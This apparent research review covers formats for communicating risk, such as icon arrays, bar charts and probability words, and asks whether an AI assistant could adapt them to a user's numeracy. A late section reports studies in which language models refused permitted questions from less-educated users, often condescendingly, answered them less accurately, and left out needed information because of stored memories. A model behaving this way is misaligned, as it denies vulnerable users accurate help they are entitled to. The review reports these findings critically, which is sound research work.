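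Arrays can therefore narrow the gap between people of low and high numeracy while creating one between people of low and high graph literacy. But even people with low graph literacy did better with the arrays than without them. The researchers added the arrays to the numbers, so nobody had to rely on the arrays alone. Garcia-Retamero and colleagues suggest analogies or training in using graphs for readers with low graph literacy.

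Pictures that leave out the unaffected cases can exaggerate a benefit. *The effects of numeracy and presentation format on judgments of contingency* summarises research by Stone and colleagues in which a safer product reduced a harm from 30 to 15 in 5,000 users. People would pay more for the product if a graphic highlighted only the users harmed than if they saw numbers. A picture of 30 figures next to 15 shows that the harm has halved, but not that it was already very rare. When the graphic also showed everyone at risk, the extra willingness to pay disappeared. An assistant that drew only the lost records, as three marked squares beside two, would exaggerate the benefit in a similar way.

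A risk can seem smaller when a picture shows the unaffected people as well as the affected ones. Galesic and colleagues found that risks seemed less serious in icon arrays than as numbers, perhaps because the many unaffected icons attracted attention. In Keller and Siegrist's study, women rated the test results as less risky with the pictogram than with the other two formats. Galesic and colleagues also found that the same risk seemed more serious in a larger array, such as one with 1,000 icons instead of 100.

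Arrays can also have the opposite effect on feelings. Colomé, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Tubau (2018), in *Too Worried to Judge*, gave 143 psychology students information about breast cancer and high blood pressure, either as natural frequencies in text or as arrays of 100 human figures. In the cancer scenario, 4 of 100 women over 50 had breast cancer. A mammogram was positive for 3 of those 4 and for 12 of the other 96, so 3 of the 15 women with a positive result, or 20%, had cancer. In the blood pressure scenario, 12 of 36 women on a high-sodium diet, or 33%, had high blood pressure.

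The students found the arrays easier to understand. The arrays also helped them tell the two conditional probabilities apart, which they rated 3.89 and 5.20 on a scale from 1 to 8. With text, the ratings were 4.39 and 4.86, a difference that could be due to chance. But the less numerate students found the cancer array more worrying than the highly numerate did (5.8 against 4.8). With text, both groups rated their worry at about 5.

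The evidence for this extra worry is weak. It depends on an interaction between disease, format and numeracy that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051), and there was no such difference for high blood pressure. The researchers had chosen human figures because they expected them to have more emotional impact. The format did not change how strongly students recommended a mammogram. An assistant could show lost records as plain squares, which might cause less alarm, though the study did not compare icons.

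### Moving icons

Animating an icon array seems to do more harm than good. In *Animated Graphics for Comparing Two Risks* (Zikmund-Fisher, Witteman and colleagues, 2012), 4,198 American adults chose between two invented treatments for thyroid cancer. The treatments worked equally well and caused fatigue equally often, but one caused mouth and throat problems in 16% of patients and the other in 14%.

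Participants saw one of ten kinds of icon array. In the simplest, the marked icons stood still in a block at the bottom. Other versions scattered them to show that side effects strike at random, added them one at a time, or shuffled them. Some scattered icons later settled into a block. The researchers split participants by subjective numeracy and recorded how many chose the better treatment:

| Array | Lower subjective numeracy | Higher subjective numeracy | Difference |
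|---|---|---|---|
| Still, in a block | 74.3% | 84.8% | 10.5 points |
| Still, scattered | 72.2% | 76.6% | 4.4 points |
| Added one at a time, in a block | 75.2% | 86.3% | 11.1 points |
| Scattered, shuffled by the reader | 72.9% | 67.6% | −5.3 points |

None of the eight animated versions did significantly better than the still block on any measure, and several did worse. The shuffled array removed the more numerate group's advantage, but only by making that group worse at choosing. The researchers suggest that numerate people tend to count the icons, which is hard when the icons move.

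Even with the still block, only 47% of the lower-numeracy group and 65% of the higher-numeracy group could say afterwards which treatment caused more mouth and throat problems. They were survey respondents with no illness to treat, so real patients might have looked more carefully. But the two treatments differed by two icons, and the shop owner's options, 3% and 2%, differ by only one. If the same difficulty arises with software risks, her assistant should also state the difference in words and numbers.

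### Icon arrays against bar charts

A bar chart takes less space than an icon array and is more familiar. In *Graphical Perception of Icon Arrays versus Bar Charts for Value Comparisons*, Kandel, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well people read each at a glance. For their first experiment, they analysed answers from 341 people, who saw two values out of 100 for two seconds and then estimated the difference. Some versions showed the two values side by side, some showed a single chart with the difference in yellow, and some combined both designs.

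| When people compared two charts | Average error with icon arrays | Average error with bar charts |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 5.05 points | 5.39 points |
| Side by side, difference in yellow | 3.45 points | 4.75 points |

People were more accurate with icon arrays than with bar charts, whether they scored high or low on a short test of numeracy and graph literacy. The researchers had expected bar charts to be better for low scorers. Colouring the difference also reduced errors, especially with icon arrays, where it cut the average error by almost a third.

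In the second experiment, people had three seconds to look at charts for two drugs and choose one. More accurate charts did not always lead to better choices. When the drugs were equally effective, high scorers chose the one with the bar chart 55% of the time, and when they chose the worse drug, it had a bar chart 61% of the time. Low scorers' mistakes tended to favour drugs shown with plain side-by-side charts, even though people in the first experiment had underestimated differences in that layout.

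An assistant that showed one option as a bar chart and the other as an icon array could therefore sway the choice without misstating either risk. Using the same kind of chart for both would avoid this. The experiments are weaker evidence about careful reading, since the charts disappeared after a few seconds and showed no numbers other than the top of the scale. Someone deciding about her business records could take longer and count the icons.

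The combined test also can't show whether an individual had trouble with numbers or with graphs. Colouring icons may have drawbacks too, since Kandel and colleagues cite research in which highlighting parts of an icon array led people to overestimate a probability.

### Probability words

Medicine has an official vocabulary for side effects. Vromans, Pauws and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, give the European Commission's recommended terms:

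| Term | Share of people affected |
|---|---|
| Very common | 10% or more |
| Common | 1% to under 10% |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to under 1% |
| Rare | 0.01% to under 0.1% |
| Very rare | Under 0.01% |

On this scale, the shop owner's risks of 3% and 2% are both "common", though in everyday English both are "unlikely". Someone who doesn't know the official definitions could take "common" to mean a much higher risk.

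In one study, 141 Dutch cancer patients and survivors imagined that they had advanced colon cancer and were considering chemotherapy. Each person read about four side effects. Half the participants saw only words, and half saw words with numbers. They then estimated their own chance of each side effect.

| What people read | Average estimate of their own chance |
|---|---|
| "Common" | 67.5% |
| "Common", 10 out of 100 | 33.6% |
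| "Very common" | 74.9% |
| "Very common", 40 out of 100 | 53.7% |

People who saw only words gave higher and less accurate estimates. They also barely distinguished the two levels of risk. The true probabilities were 30 percentage points apart, but average estimates differed by only about 7 points with words alone, compared with 20 points when people also saw numbers.

Some of the error comes from the vocabulary. "Very common" covers 10% to 100%, so an estimate of 75% fits the official definition, even though the researchers scored it as 35 points too high. The study's Dutch word for "common", *vaak*, also means "often", which suggests a rate well above 10%. Other words or languages might produce smaller errors.

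Even readers who saw "10 out of 100" still put their own chance at 34% on average, but this doesn't prove that they misunderstood the figure. They were estimating their own risk, and about three quarters had already experienced fatigue, one of the four side effects. Someone who tired easily during an earlier treatment might reasonably expect a higher risk than the average patient.

For two of the side effects, the text tailored the group, though not the format, to the reader, with descriptions such as "men like you, aged between 65 and 69 years with advanced colon cancer". With words alone, people gave higher estimates when the group resembled them (79% instead of 71% for "very common"), but the description made almost no difference with numbers. If this holds for other risks, a phrase like "common among shops like yours" could alarm a shop owner more than "common", and giving a number would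 limit the effect.

Vromans and colleagues recommend adding numbers to words, and earlier studies of side effects also found lower estimates when people saw both. But their experiment had no group that saw only numbers, so it can't show that the words were useful. Words may even do harm, since a 2016 trial by Knapp and colleagues found that combining them with numbers increased the perceived risk of side effects. Vromans and colleagues also used self-rated numeracy only as a statistical control, so their experiment doesn't show whether numbers helped less numerate people more or less than others. The evidence is a strong reason not to use words alone, but it gives little support for adding "common" to a message that already includes the number.

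### Calling a risk "high"

"Common" describes how often something happens, while calling a risk "high" also judges it. The shop owner might accept a 3% risk of losing a day's orders even though a 3% risk of losing ten years of records was unacceptable. An evaluative label can help someone who understands a number but doesn't know what to make of it. *Beyond Fracture Probability* reports that patients whose fracture risk is at least 20% often see it as low or intermediate. Doctors consider that risk high, and a label would tell patients so.

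However, whether a risk is labeled "high" depends on someone's threshold. The same article describes a study in which women with osteoporosis or at risk of a fracture gave the lowest fracture risk at which they would accept medication. The median was 10% for women with higher numeracy and 5% for women with lower numeracy. A doctor who called a 7% risk "high" would therefore be agreeing with the typical woman in the lower-numeracy group only. The difference might reflect how the women understood percentages, how much they feared a fracture, or both.

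Some medical calculators give a risk meaning by turning it into an age, telling a person that their heart is like that of someone older. A systematic review found that people perceived more risk and felt worse when they saw their "heart age" than when they saw the probability itself, especially if their heart age was higher than their real age. In four of five trials, heart age combined with counselling led to better control of risk factors than usual care, but there is little evidence that heart age motivates people more than a plain probability does.

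An assistant describing a software risk would have no medical guideline to take a threshold from. If it called a 3% chance of data loss "high", it would be making part of the decision it had asked the shop owner to make. It could instead give her a fact to judge by, such as how often similar shops lose their records, although researchers still disagree about whether patients should see that kind of comparison.

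## When adapting to the person beats one good format for everyone

The shop owner's assistant could send every user the same message or choose a format for each person. Choosing improves comprehension only if different people understand different formats best and the assistant can tell those people apart well enough. Even a perfect numeracy test won't improve comprehension if one format is best for everyone.

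### How much error adaptation can bear

Suppose half of the assistant's users have low numeracy and half have high numeracy. Format A is a short sentence with an icon array, and format B is a compact table of percentages. These invented figures give the share of each group that would understand the risk:

| | Low numeracy | High numeracy | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | 70% | 90% | 80% |
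| B for everyone | 45% | 92% | 68.5% |
| A for low numeracy, B for high | 70% | 92% | 81% |

Perfect adaptation beats giving everyone A by one percentage point, but the assistant would sometimes guess wrong. If it misclassifies a share *e* of each group, comprehension is 70 − 25*e* among the less numerate, who get B when it guesses wrong, and 92 − 2*e* among the highly numerate. The average is 81 − 13.5*e*, so adaptation does worse than giving everyone A once *e* exceeds 1 ÷ 13.5, or about 7%.

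The result depends heavily on how many of the highly numerate understand A. If only 80% do, giving everyone A means 75% of people understand. Adapting the format gives 81 − 18.5*e* percent, which is higher as long as *e* is below 6 ÷ 18.5, or about 32%.

For groups of equal size, the highest tolerable error is G ÷ (G + L), where G is what the highly numerate gain by switching from A to B and L is what the less numerate lose. This is 2 ÷ (2 + 25), or about 7%, in the first example and 12 ÷ (12 + 25), or about 32%, in the second. If the groups differ in size, each term is weighted by its group's share of readers. If only a quarter of readers are in the low-numeracy group, the tolerable error in the first example rises to about 19%.

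The rough model of short numeracy tests supplies some error rates to compare with these limits:

| Sorting method | Error | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (A for everyone) | | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| One question | 27% | 77.4% | 76.0% |
| Three questions | 18% | 78.6% | 77.7% |
| Seven questions | 9% | 79.8% | 79.3% |

Even seven questions aren't accurate enough in the first example, while one question is enough in the second.

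These averages don't show that adaptation can hurt the less numerate. They understand A best in both examples, so adaptation can't help them more than giving everyone A would, and every wrong guess hurts them. In the second example, sorting by one question lowers their comprehension from 70% to 63% and raises that of the highly numerate from 80% to 89%, so the gap grows from 10 points to 26.

A cautious designer could give B only to people who answer all three test questions correctly. In the same model, 39% of the highly numerate would pass, but only 2% of the less numerate. Average comprehension in the second example would be 77.1%, and the less numerate would lose only half a percentage point. In the first example, the average would be 80.1%, a gain that would hardly justify the time people spend on the test.

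### Whether different readers need different formats

Educational researchers, who face the same question when they match teaching to pupils' ability, call it an aptitude–treatment interaction when the effect of a teaching method depends on the pupil. An interaction justifies adaptation only if it is a reversal, in which one group does better with format A and the other with format B. The Estatin experiment found an interaction without a reversal. Icon arrays prevented more errors among less numerate people, but they also helped highly numerate people, so neither group had a reason to prefer the numbers alone.

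Experiments give little sign that the best format changes with a person's numeracy. *Risk communication in tables versus text* reports a trial of "fact boxes", which are simple tables of a treatment's benefits and harms. People across levels of education and numeracy understood the tables better than text with the same content. The advantage was about 0.4 standard deviations, which the researchers call large for a change of format. After six weeks, people who had seen the tables also remembered slightly more (29.8% against 27.7%).

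Two studies compared good formats and found none clearly better than the others. *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* recruited 407 people, with equal numbers of high and low scorers on numeracy and graph literacy. Participants saw the five-year risks of stroke and death after three treatments for a narrowed neck artery. Their understanding did not differ significantly between the icon array and the bar graph. *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70* reports no evidence of even a medium-sized difference between a well-designed block of text, a bar graph and an icon array.

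Two formats could have equal averages, though, even if each worked better for a different group, because the opposite effects would cancel out. With 407 people, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting an overall difference of about 0.28 standard deviations. A difference between the effects in two equal groups would have to be twice as large for the study to have the same chance of detecting it. Smaller studies are even less reliable for detecting such differences. *Revisiting the Open Sampling format* compared a graphical format with a description of the same gambles. The effect of format on the quality of people's choices depended on numeracy in a study of 272 people but not in one of 121.

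The best evidence for a reversal concerns graph literacy. Gaissmaier, Tiede and Garcia-Retamero (2023), in *The Lure of Beauty*, gave 160 students at the University of Granada information about aspirin, ibuprofen and paracetamol. Each student received either numbers or graphs showing how many patients had benefits and side effects with each drug and with a placebo. The students answered questions with the information in front of them, then again from memory after a two-hour break.

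| Average knowledge score | Numbers | Graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Low graph literacy | 76.2% | 66.7% |
| High graph literacy | 70.3% | 77.4% |

If the two groups were equal in size, giving everyone numbers would produce an average of 73.3%, and perfect matching would produce 76.8%. Matching would still have the higher average as long as fewer than about 43% of readers received the wrong format, and even a poor test could keep errors below that level.

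This estimate is probably too generous. After statistical controls, numbers had a 12.2-point advantage for students with low graph literacy, but graphs had only a 3.7-point advantage for those with high graph literacy, which could have been due to chance. With these figures, the tolerable error falls to about 23%, and perfect matching gains less than two points. Matching gains nothing if graphs have no real advantage for the second group. Half the students also picked their own format, so the comparison between numbers and graphs was only partly random. However, Gaissmaier and colleagues had earlier found a similar interaction in a more diverse sample, and they expect larger differences in the general population, where graph literacy varies more.

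If graph literacy matters this much, numeracy alone is a poor basis for choosing between numbers and pictures. In *Improving comprehension and communication of risks about health*, which studied a national US sample, visual aids were most useful to people with low numeracy but high graph literacy. That combination may be uncommon among the people who most need help. In *Graph literacy matters*, a sample of people eligible for Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes, had an average graph literacy score of 1.47, compared with 2.21 in a general American sample. Those with lower self-rated numeracy also tended to have lower graph literacy. An assistant that used pictures for everyone with low numeracy would therefore show them to many people who have trouble reading graphs.

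Combining formats could remove the need to sort people. Graphs replaced the numbers in the painkiller experiment, but when Okan and colleagues added icon arrays to the numbers, people with low graph literacy also benefited. Gaissmaier and colleagues suggest adding figures and a plain description to a graph, and they cite research in which this helped people with less graph literacy. In the first example, a designer who improved A until 92% of the highly numerate understood it would do as well as perfect adaptation without asking anyone any questions.

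### Trials of adapted formats

There is no known trial in which researchers measured people's numeracy and used the scores to choose each person's risk format, though one may exist. In 2013, Trevena and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether adapting decision aids to people's numeracy and graph literacy would help, because too few studies had examined how these abilities affect people's use of the aids. They thought it might be better to design aids that work for people at all levels of ability and to teach staff to explain the information, since busy clinics can't easily test patients.

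Cokely and colleagues proposed the waiting-room tablet but did not test whether it would improve understanding. They argue that "one size cannot fit all" because some situations demand more numeracy than others. Yet they also recommend visual aids and natural frequencies, which most people can understand, wherever these are practical. They suggest that a short test could also show that someone considering a loan or elective surgery can interpret the risks as presented. Used this way, the test would check whether the person is ready to decide, and the format could stay the same.

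Some trials come close to testing whether adapting to the person helps. *The Impact of Health Literacy–Sensitive Design and Heart Age* describes a trial that randomly assigned people to a decision aid designed for readers with low health literacy, a standard decision aid, or existing patient information. Health literacy is a broader skill than numeracy and includes reading. Random assignment can show whether different readers do better with different aids, but not whether an assistant could sort real readers accurately enough for adapting to help.

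A single aid might also help everyone while helping people with lower health literacy more. *Addressing health literacy in patient decision aids* mentions a study in which men's knowledge rose after they used a prostate cancer decision aid, by 1.27 points out of 10 among those with adequate health literacy and by 2.05 among those with inadequate health literacy. The study only compared the men before and after they used the aid, and the review gives no test of whether the two gains differed. Still, a single aid that narrowed the gap in this way would reduce the need to adapt formats to each person.

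A convincing trial of adaptation would compare it with the best single format. If researchers compared it with an ordinary leaflet instead, they would credit adaptation with any improvement that came from better design. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in correct answers from 80% to 81%, with one question per person, they would need roughly 25,000 people in each group. Detecting an increase from 75% to 81% would take about 740 per group. Trials are therefore practical mainly where the benefit is large enough to matter.

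### Letting readers choose

If people knew which format they understood best, the assistant could ask them. Gaissmaier and colleagues tested whether people know this. They showed half of their students a short example of each format and let them choose, and they randomly assigned the other half to numbers or graphs.

Of the 80 students who could choose, 50 chose graphs. Their average graph literacy was 82%, compared with 83% for the students who chose numbers, and the two groups had similar numeracy. Overall knowledge was 71.7% with a choice and 70.8% without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six points or more, so a small benefit from choosing remains possible.

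Students with a choice scored higher on questions about exact figures (67.0% against 61.9%). This advantage seems to depend on the analysis, because the effect of choice no longer differed clearly between question types when the researchers treated numeracy differently. On questions about the main message, such as which painkiller was worst overall, students with a choice scored slightly lower (76.5% against 79.6%), but this could also be chance.

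If readers' choices were unrelated to their skill, with 62.5% of each graph-literacy group choosing graphs, the average score would be about 72.5%, based on the earlier table. That is slightly below the 73.3% from giving everyone numbers, and more than four points below perfect matching.

Students apparently chose formats by how attractive they looked. Those who chose their format rated it more attractive than those assigned it at random did (3.70 against 3.35 out of 5 overall). Part of this difference may have arisen after the choice, since people tend to like things more once they have picked them. Students who chose graphs also rated the information more accessible, but such ratings were largely unrelated to how much students knew. An assistant that asked "Was this clear?" would therefore learn little about whether the shop owner had understood.

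The students were well educated and had no illness to treat, and people facing a real decision might choose more carefully. But *Tailoring risk communication to improve comprehension* (2016) reports a similar problem in a survey of 361 women at high risk of breast cancer. The women first said which of five formats would be clearest, then interpreted risks in all five. Their initial preferences were unrelated to their overall comprehension. Less numerate women were more likely to prefer graphical formats. Women who preferred numbers understood both kinds equally well, but those who preferred graphical formats understood them less well than numbers, so following preferences would have given some women a format that was harder for them.

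Women with lower comprehension were more likely to change their preference after trying all five formats. Trying formats out might therefore improve people's choices, but a change of preference doesn't prove that the new choice was better. Trying them all for every approval request would also take a long time.

People sometimes do better with the formats they prefer. Gaissmaier and colleagues cite earlier studies that found this, as well as others that found no relation. In the Medicaid sample, 39.2% preferred a table, and the sample also seemed to understand information better in that format.

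A popular format may also be unable to show the risk in question. In *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?*, a survey of 858 parents and professionals, an array of 100 human figures was the favourite overall. But people who answered either none or two of the numeracy questions correctly preferred an array of 10 figures, which can't show the difference between the shop owner's 3% and 2% without dividing a figure. Words, the second most popular option at 18%, can't show that difference either.

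### A simple layer with detail on request

The assistant could show everyone the same short message and let them open more detail, instead of choosing a format for each reader. The shop owner's message might read: "Each year, 3 of every 100 shops like yours lose their records. With the change, it would be 2 of every 100." Below it, she could open an icon array, the ten-year figures or an explanation of how the assistant made the estimate.

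This design avoids the worst errors in the invented examples because less numerate readers always see format A. Highly numerate readers who want the table can open it. If all of them did, and the table confused nobody else, this design would achieve the same comprehension as perfect adaptation without requiring a numeracy test.

Bonner and colleagues give a related reason for layers. They see a strong case for making numbers available to every patient, but they are less sure that numbers always have to come first. Someone who only needs to know that a risk calls for action might understand a plain statement more reliably. They stress that this idea still needs evidence. The shop owner, however, needs both figures in the first layer because she has to weigh a cost against a one-point reduction in risk.

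The main weakness of detail on request is that people have to request it. Someone who has misread a message may see no reason to look further. *Impact of numeracy on understanding of prostate cancer risk reduction* notes another obstacle, which is that patients who have trouble with numbers may be too embarrassed or ashamed to ask for clarification. Pressing a button in private could be less embarrassing than asking a doctor, but this is a guess, because the evidence comes from clinics rather than software.

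The extra layer could also make things worse if it is too demanding. *Cool but Counterproductive*, as summarised by Trevena and colleagues, reports an experiment in which people who used an interactive program to draw pictures of risks from given numbers knew less afterwards and made poorer decisions than people who saw static pictures. Other interactive formats had better results. In one game, people clicked on squares in a grid until they uncovered a case of harm, and this made more and less numerate people's perceptions of the risk more alike. But the game also stirred stronger emotions, and more similar perceptions aren't necessarily more accurate. A layer that opens a finished picture is safer than one where the shop owner has to draw it.

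### Asking readers to restate the risk

Doctors sometimes ask patients to explain a treatment in their own words, a technique called teach-back. The assistant could do the same with a risk and try another format if the person's answer showed a misunderstanding. This would check whether they understood the message, which a numeracy test can only predict.

In the first invented example, 80 of 100 readers understand format A. Suppose the check identifies 18 of the 20 who don't, and also flags 8 who do. If the second format helps 6 of those 18 and confuses none of the 8, comprehension rises to 86%, compared with 81% for perfect adaptation. Helping one of the 18 would match that 81%. But the people who don't understand A may struggle with every format, so the second attempt could help far fewer of them than you would expect from B's average score.

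The choice of question also matters, because the shop owner could repeat "3 of every 100" without knowing whether it referred to shops or orders. A yes-or-no question would be even weaker, because half of those who had misunderstood would pass by guessing. A better question would ask her what might happen to her records if she left things as they were, how likely that was, and how the change would affect that likelihood. It should not require new arithmetic, because that would test her numeracy again.

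Some evidence suggests that a quiz does little by itself. In research that Trevena and colleagues describe, icon arrays and quizzes together stopped anecdotes from influencing people's choice of heart treatment, but further work showed that the icon arrays were responsible. However, people who answered the quiz wrongly were not given a new explanation, which the assistant's check would be meant to prompt.

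Checks can also be unpleasant. In the fact-box trial, 15% of participants commented on how they had done on the comprehension and numeracy questions. Many seemed distressed or tried to justify a low score by mentioning their schooling, age or health. Bonner and colleagues likewise warn that objective numeracy tests intimidate many people, including doctors. The assistant could make clear that it is checking its own explanation, for example by writing "I want to be sure I explained this properly." Even so, a check on every small request would soon annoy people, so checks make most sense for decisions where a misunderstanding would have serious consequences.

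### Adapting the format and tailoring the estimate

Health researchers often use "tailoring" to mean giving a person a risk estimate based on their own characteristics, rather than adapting the format. If shops with old backup software lose their records more often, the shop owner's risk might be 5% instead of the general 3%. Telling her 5% changes the facts in the message and requires information about her shop. Adapting only the format, for example by showing that 5% as an icon array, requires information about her as a reader.

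Evidence that tailored estimates help therefore doesn't show that adapting the format helps. Trevena and colleagues cite a review which found that information based on people's own risk factors improved their knowledge more than generic information did. Most of the research concerned cancer screening, so they question how far the finding applies to other decisions. Harris, Noble and Lowers reviewed eleven studies of tailored risk information in clinical settings, eight of them randomized trials, to see whether the way the information was presented made a difference. They found relatively modest benefits, and the conversation between patient and clinician seemed to matter.

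An experiment that changes the estimate and the format together can't show which one helped. Vromans and colleagues separated the two in their study of chemotherapy side effects, but used only a few characteristics to define the group. The prediction models that doctors use for cancer use many more, and can let patients enter their own details and see how each one changes the risk.

Tailoring an estimate to the shop owner, unlike changing only its format, makes it less statistically reliable, because the more closely other shops must match hers, the fewer there are to count. If the assistant has records for only 20 such shops, one loss in a year gives a risk of 5% and two give 10%, so a single extra loss would double the figure it shows her.

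## How an AI system could estimate numeracy and choose a format

To fit a format to the shop owner, her assistant would have to gather evidence about her, estimate her numeracy, choose a format, write the explanation and check that she understood it. Researchers have tested parts of this process, mostly for other purposes. No known experiment has combined these steps and measured whether people understood a risk better as a result.

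### What the assistant has to go on

The assistant could test the shop owner, ask her to rate herself, or use information it already has, such as her messages, past decisions and any stored notes about her. Much recent work on language models, the software behind chatbots, uses existing information because the user doesn't have to do anything extra. This work mostly estimates how much people know about a subject, which is different from numeracy.

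*ProfiLLM* (2025) describes a system that estimates users' proficiency in computer security from their chats alone. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) covers several ways for a model to judge expertise from a single question. The model can state its estimate directly, reason first, take a majority vote of several attempts, or judge aspects such as terminology and reasoning style separately and then combine the results.

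*ExPerT* (2026) also uses the way people type to predict their expertise. It compared its predictions with people's ratings of their own expertise, so a perfect score would only mean that the model had reproduced those ratings. Self-ratings would be a poor target for numeracy, because more than a third of people fall in the top half on either self-ratings or test scores and in the bottom half on the other.

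Chatbots may tend to overestimate their users' expertise. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) analysed 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, comparing each user's apparent expertise with the apparent level of Copilot's replies. The replies were too advanced for the user in 57.4% of conversations and too basic in 4.2%. Both figures come from labels given to the conversations, not from tests of the users. If the same tendency affected risk messages, the most common mistake would be to send the compact table to someone who needed the sentence and the icon array.

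Personalising a chatbot can also affect how people seek advice and share information, as Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) found in *Tailored to you*. In their study, 992 people asked language models for advice on five consecutive days. Some models drew on earlier conversations, some on a survey, and some on neither. The study was not about how well people understood numbers.

### A test, a self-rating or a writing sample

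The closest test of inferring numeracy from writing is in *Constructing a Testbed for Psychometric Natural Language Processing* (Abbasi, Dobolyi and Netemeyer, 2020). About 8,500 people answered 14 questions on health numeracy, such as which of four blood sugar readings fell within a patient's target range. Immediately afterwards, they wrote a few sentences about an experience that showed their knowledge of health or medicine. A program was trained to distinguish people who scored in the top quarter from those in the bottom quarter by their wording, and it was right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

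This result leaves out the middle half of people, who are the hardest to sort. If the program's scores and the test scores both follow a bell curve, 80% accuracy on the top and bottom quarters implies a correlation of about 0.58 between them. With that correlation, the program would put about 30% of all people on the wrong side of the median. Among people in the middle half, the error rate would be about 41%.

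| Method | People on the wrong side of the middle | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One well-chosen test question | About 21% | Calculated from the question's statistical model |
| Self-rating | About 35% | Calculated from its correlation with test scores |
| Short text written just after a numeracy test | About 30% | Calculated from the result for the outer quarters |
| Ordinary chat | Unknown | |

These figures are only roughly comparable because the first is measured against people's underlying ability and the next two against their scores on an imperfect test.

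The conditions also favoured the program, because everyone had just worked through numeracy problems and was writing about the same subject, in answer to a question that invited them to show what they knew. The shop owner, by contrast, writes to her assistant about invoices and late parcels. Abbasi and colleagues got better results with newer methods, and today's language models might do better still, but it is conjecture that any of them could estimate numeracy from ordinary chat.

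A program can also score well on average by recognising a writer's social group. Health numeracy tends to be lower among older people, people with less money or schooling, and certain racial groups. A program that learned such a group's typical vocabulary would underrate its highly numerate members. Abbasi and colleagues recruited half of their participants from more diverse populations so that researchers could study this problem, but their preliminary results give only overall accuracy.

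### Why fluent writing is weak evidence

*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) describes fluency as a combination of mechanical accuracy, vocabulary, organisation and coherence, none of which requires calculation. An accountant writing in her third language may make a mistake in every sentence and still see at once that 1 in 50 is a lower risk than 1 in 33, a comparison that a lawyer who writes polished prose may get wrong.

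Schooling improves both writing and numeracy, so the two are probably somewhat correlated. But many people with a high-school education are more numerate than some university graduates. If writing fluency and numeracy had a correlation of 0.4 (an invented figure), about 37% of people would be in the upper half for one and the lower half for the other.

Circumstances affect fluency too. The shop owner may be typing on her phone between customers, or a chatbot may have polished her message. Most of her messages also contain no probabilities.

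How she uses numbers might be more informative. If she reads that the risk falls from 3% to 2% and replies "so one shop fewer in a hundred?", she has correctly converted a percentage into a count. If she asks why 1 in 50 is better than 1 in 33, the assistant has learned that the 1-in-X format confuses her. Such moments are probably rare, and it is unknown how well they predict a numeracy score.

### When a guess about the user makes the answer worse

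If a model infers something about a person's education, the accuracy of its answers may change as well as their format. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B on multiple-choice questions preceded by a short biography of the user. On 817 questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native English speaker than with no biography. On 1,000 science questions, the drops were generally smaller, and GPT-4's could have been due to chance.

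Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of the questions when the user was a foreigner with little education, compared with 3.6% without a biography. In some refusals it explained that the subject seemed to be outside the person's experience. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found condescending, patronising or mocking language in about 44% of the refusals to less educated users. These models are now old, and the researchers acknowledge that some of their biographies were caricatures. The experiment also stated people's backgrounds, so it doesn't show what happens when a model has to infer them.

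A user's writing style alone can affect the quality of a model's answers. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) reports tests with questions rewritten in the styles of many imaginary people. Fourteen of these personas lowered the accuracy of every model tested, and nine of the fourteen had less than a high-school education. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens varied the fluency of real requests for help with writing tasks, producing 190,911 versions, and examined the responses of 34 models. The models mirrored weaker vocabulary and rhetoric, though not spelling mistakes, and gave noticeably worse responses to the least fluent requests than to the most fluent ones. A shop owner who writes poorly might therefore get a worse explanation of her risk, even if nobody designed the assistant to adapt to her.

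Newer evidence suggests that a stated background matters less than it did in 2024. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) gave models a stored memory containing one line about the user and measured how often their replies left out information the user needed for a decision. The researchers had expected the line to raise this rate by at least 10 percentage points in two of the models, but the largest increase was 8 points, in Gemini, for a user with English as a second language. A line saying that the user had left school at 15 made no clear difference in any model.

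Stored preferences had a much larger effect. Gemini left out needed information in 16% of cases without a stored preference and 64% with one. A long memory without the preference also raised the rate, to 40%. An assistant that adapts formats would presumably store notes like "likes short answers without many numbers". If the result carries over, such a note could lead the assistant to drop the period or the present risk from the shop owner's message, which would change the content as well as the format.

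### Choosing the format

The assistant would next need a rule for turning its estimate into a format. The two invented examples compare a sentence with an icon array (format A) and a compact table (format B). In the first example, adaptation could tolerate wrong guesses for about 7% of readers, so the assistant should send a reader B only if it is more than 93% sure that she is highly numerate. In the second, adaptation could tolerate wrong guesses for about 32% of readers, so the assistant should be more than 68% sure.

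If the two groups were equal in size, a program that misjudged 30% of each would be right 70% of the time when it judged someone highly numerate. That accuracy is too low to justify switching from format A in the first example and just high enough in the second, where average comprehension would rise from 75% to about 75.5% but comprehension among the less numerate would fall from 70% to 62.5%. An assistant with only a writing sample would therefore do better to keep format A in the first example and would have little reason to abandon it in the second.

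These thresholds depend on how much each group gains or loses from format B, which designers would have to measure for their own messages and users. Proposals for adapting risk messages tend to omit these measurements. *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps* (2026), a paper on weather forecasts, suggests a "complexity dial" that would let a language model adjust the complexity of its prose to the user's needs. The paper presents this as future work and does not test whether people at each setting would understand their forecasts better.

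### Putting a probability into words

Once the assistant has chosen a format, a language model may have to write the explanation. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested how well nine models turn probabilities into words. The models chose from fixed lists of words, so the study tested only one part of writing an explanation. They did not adapt their wording to a reader, and the study included no readers.

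The simulation produced 100 predictions by combining ten levels of likelihood, from 5% to 95%, with ten levels of certainty. A hypothetical sample size, *k*, represented certainty and ranged from 50 to 950. The model received each prediction as a list of 100 estimates. For a 5% prediction, the estimates had a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points when *k* was 50 and 0.7 points when *k* was 950.

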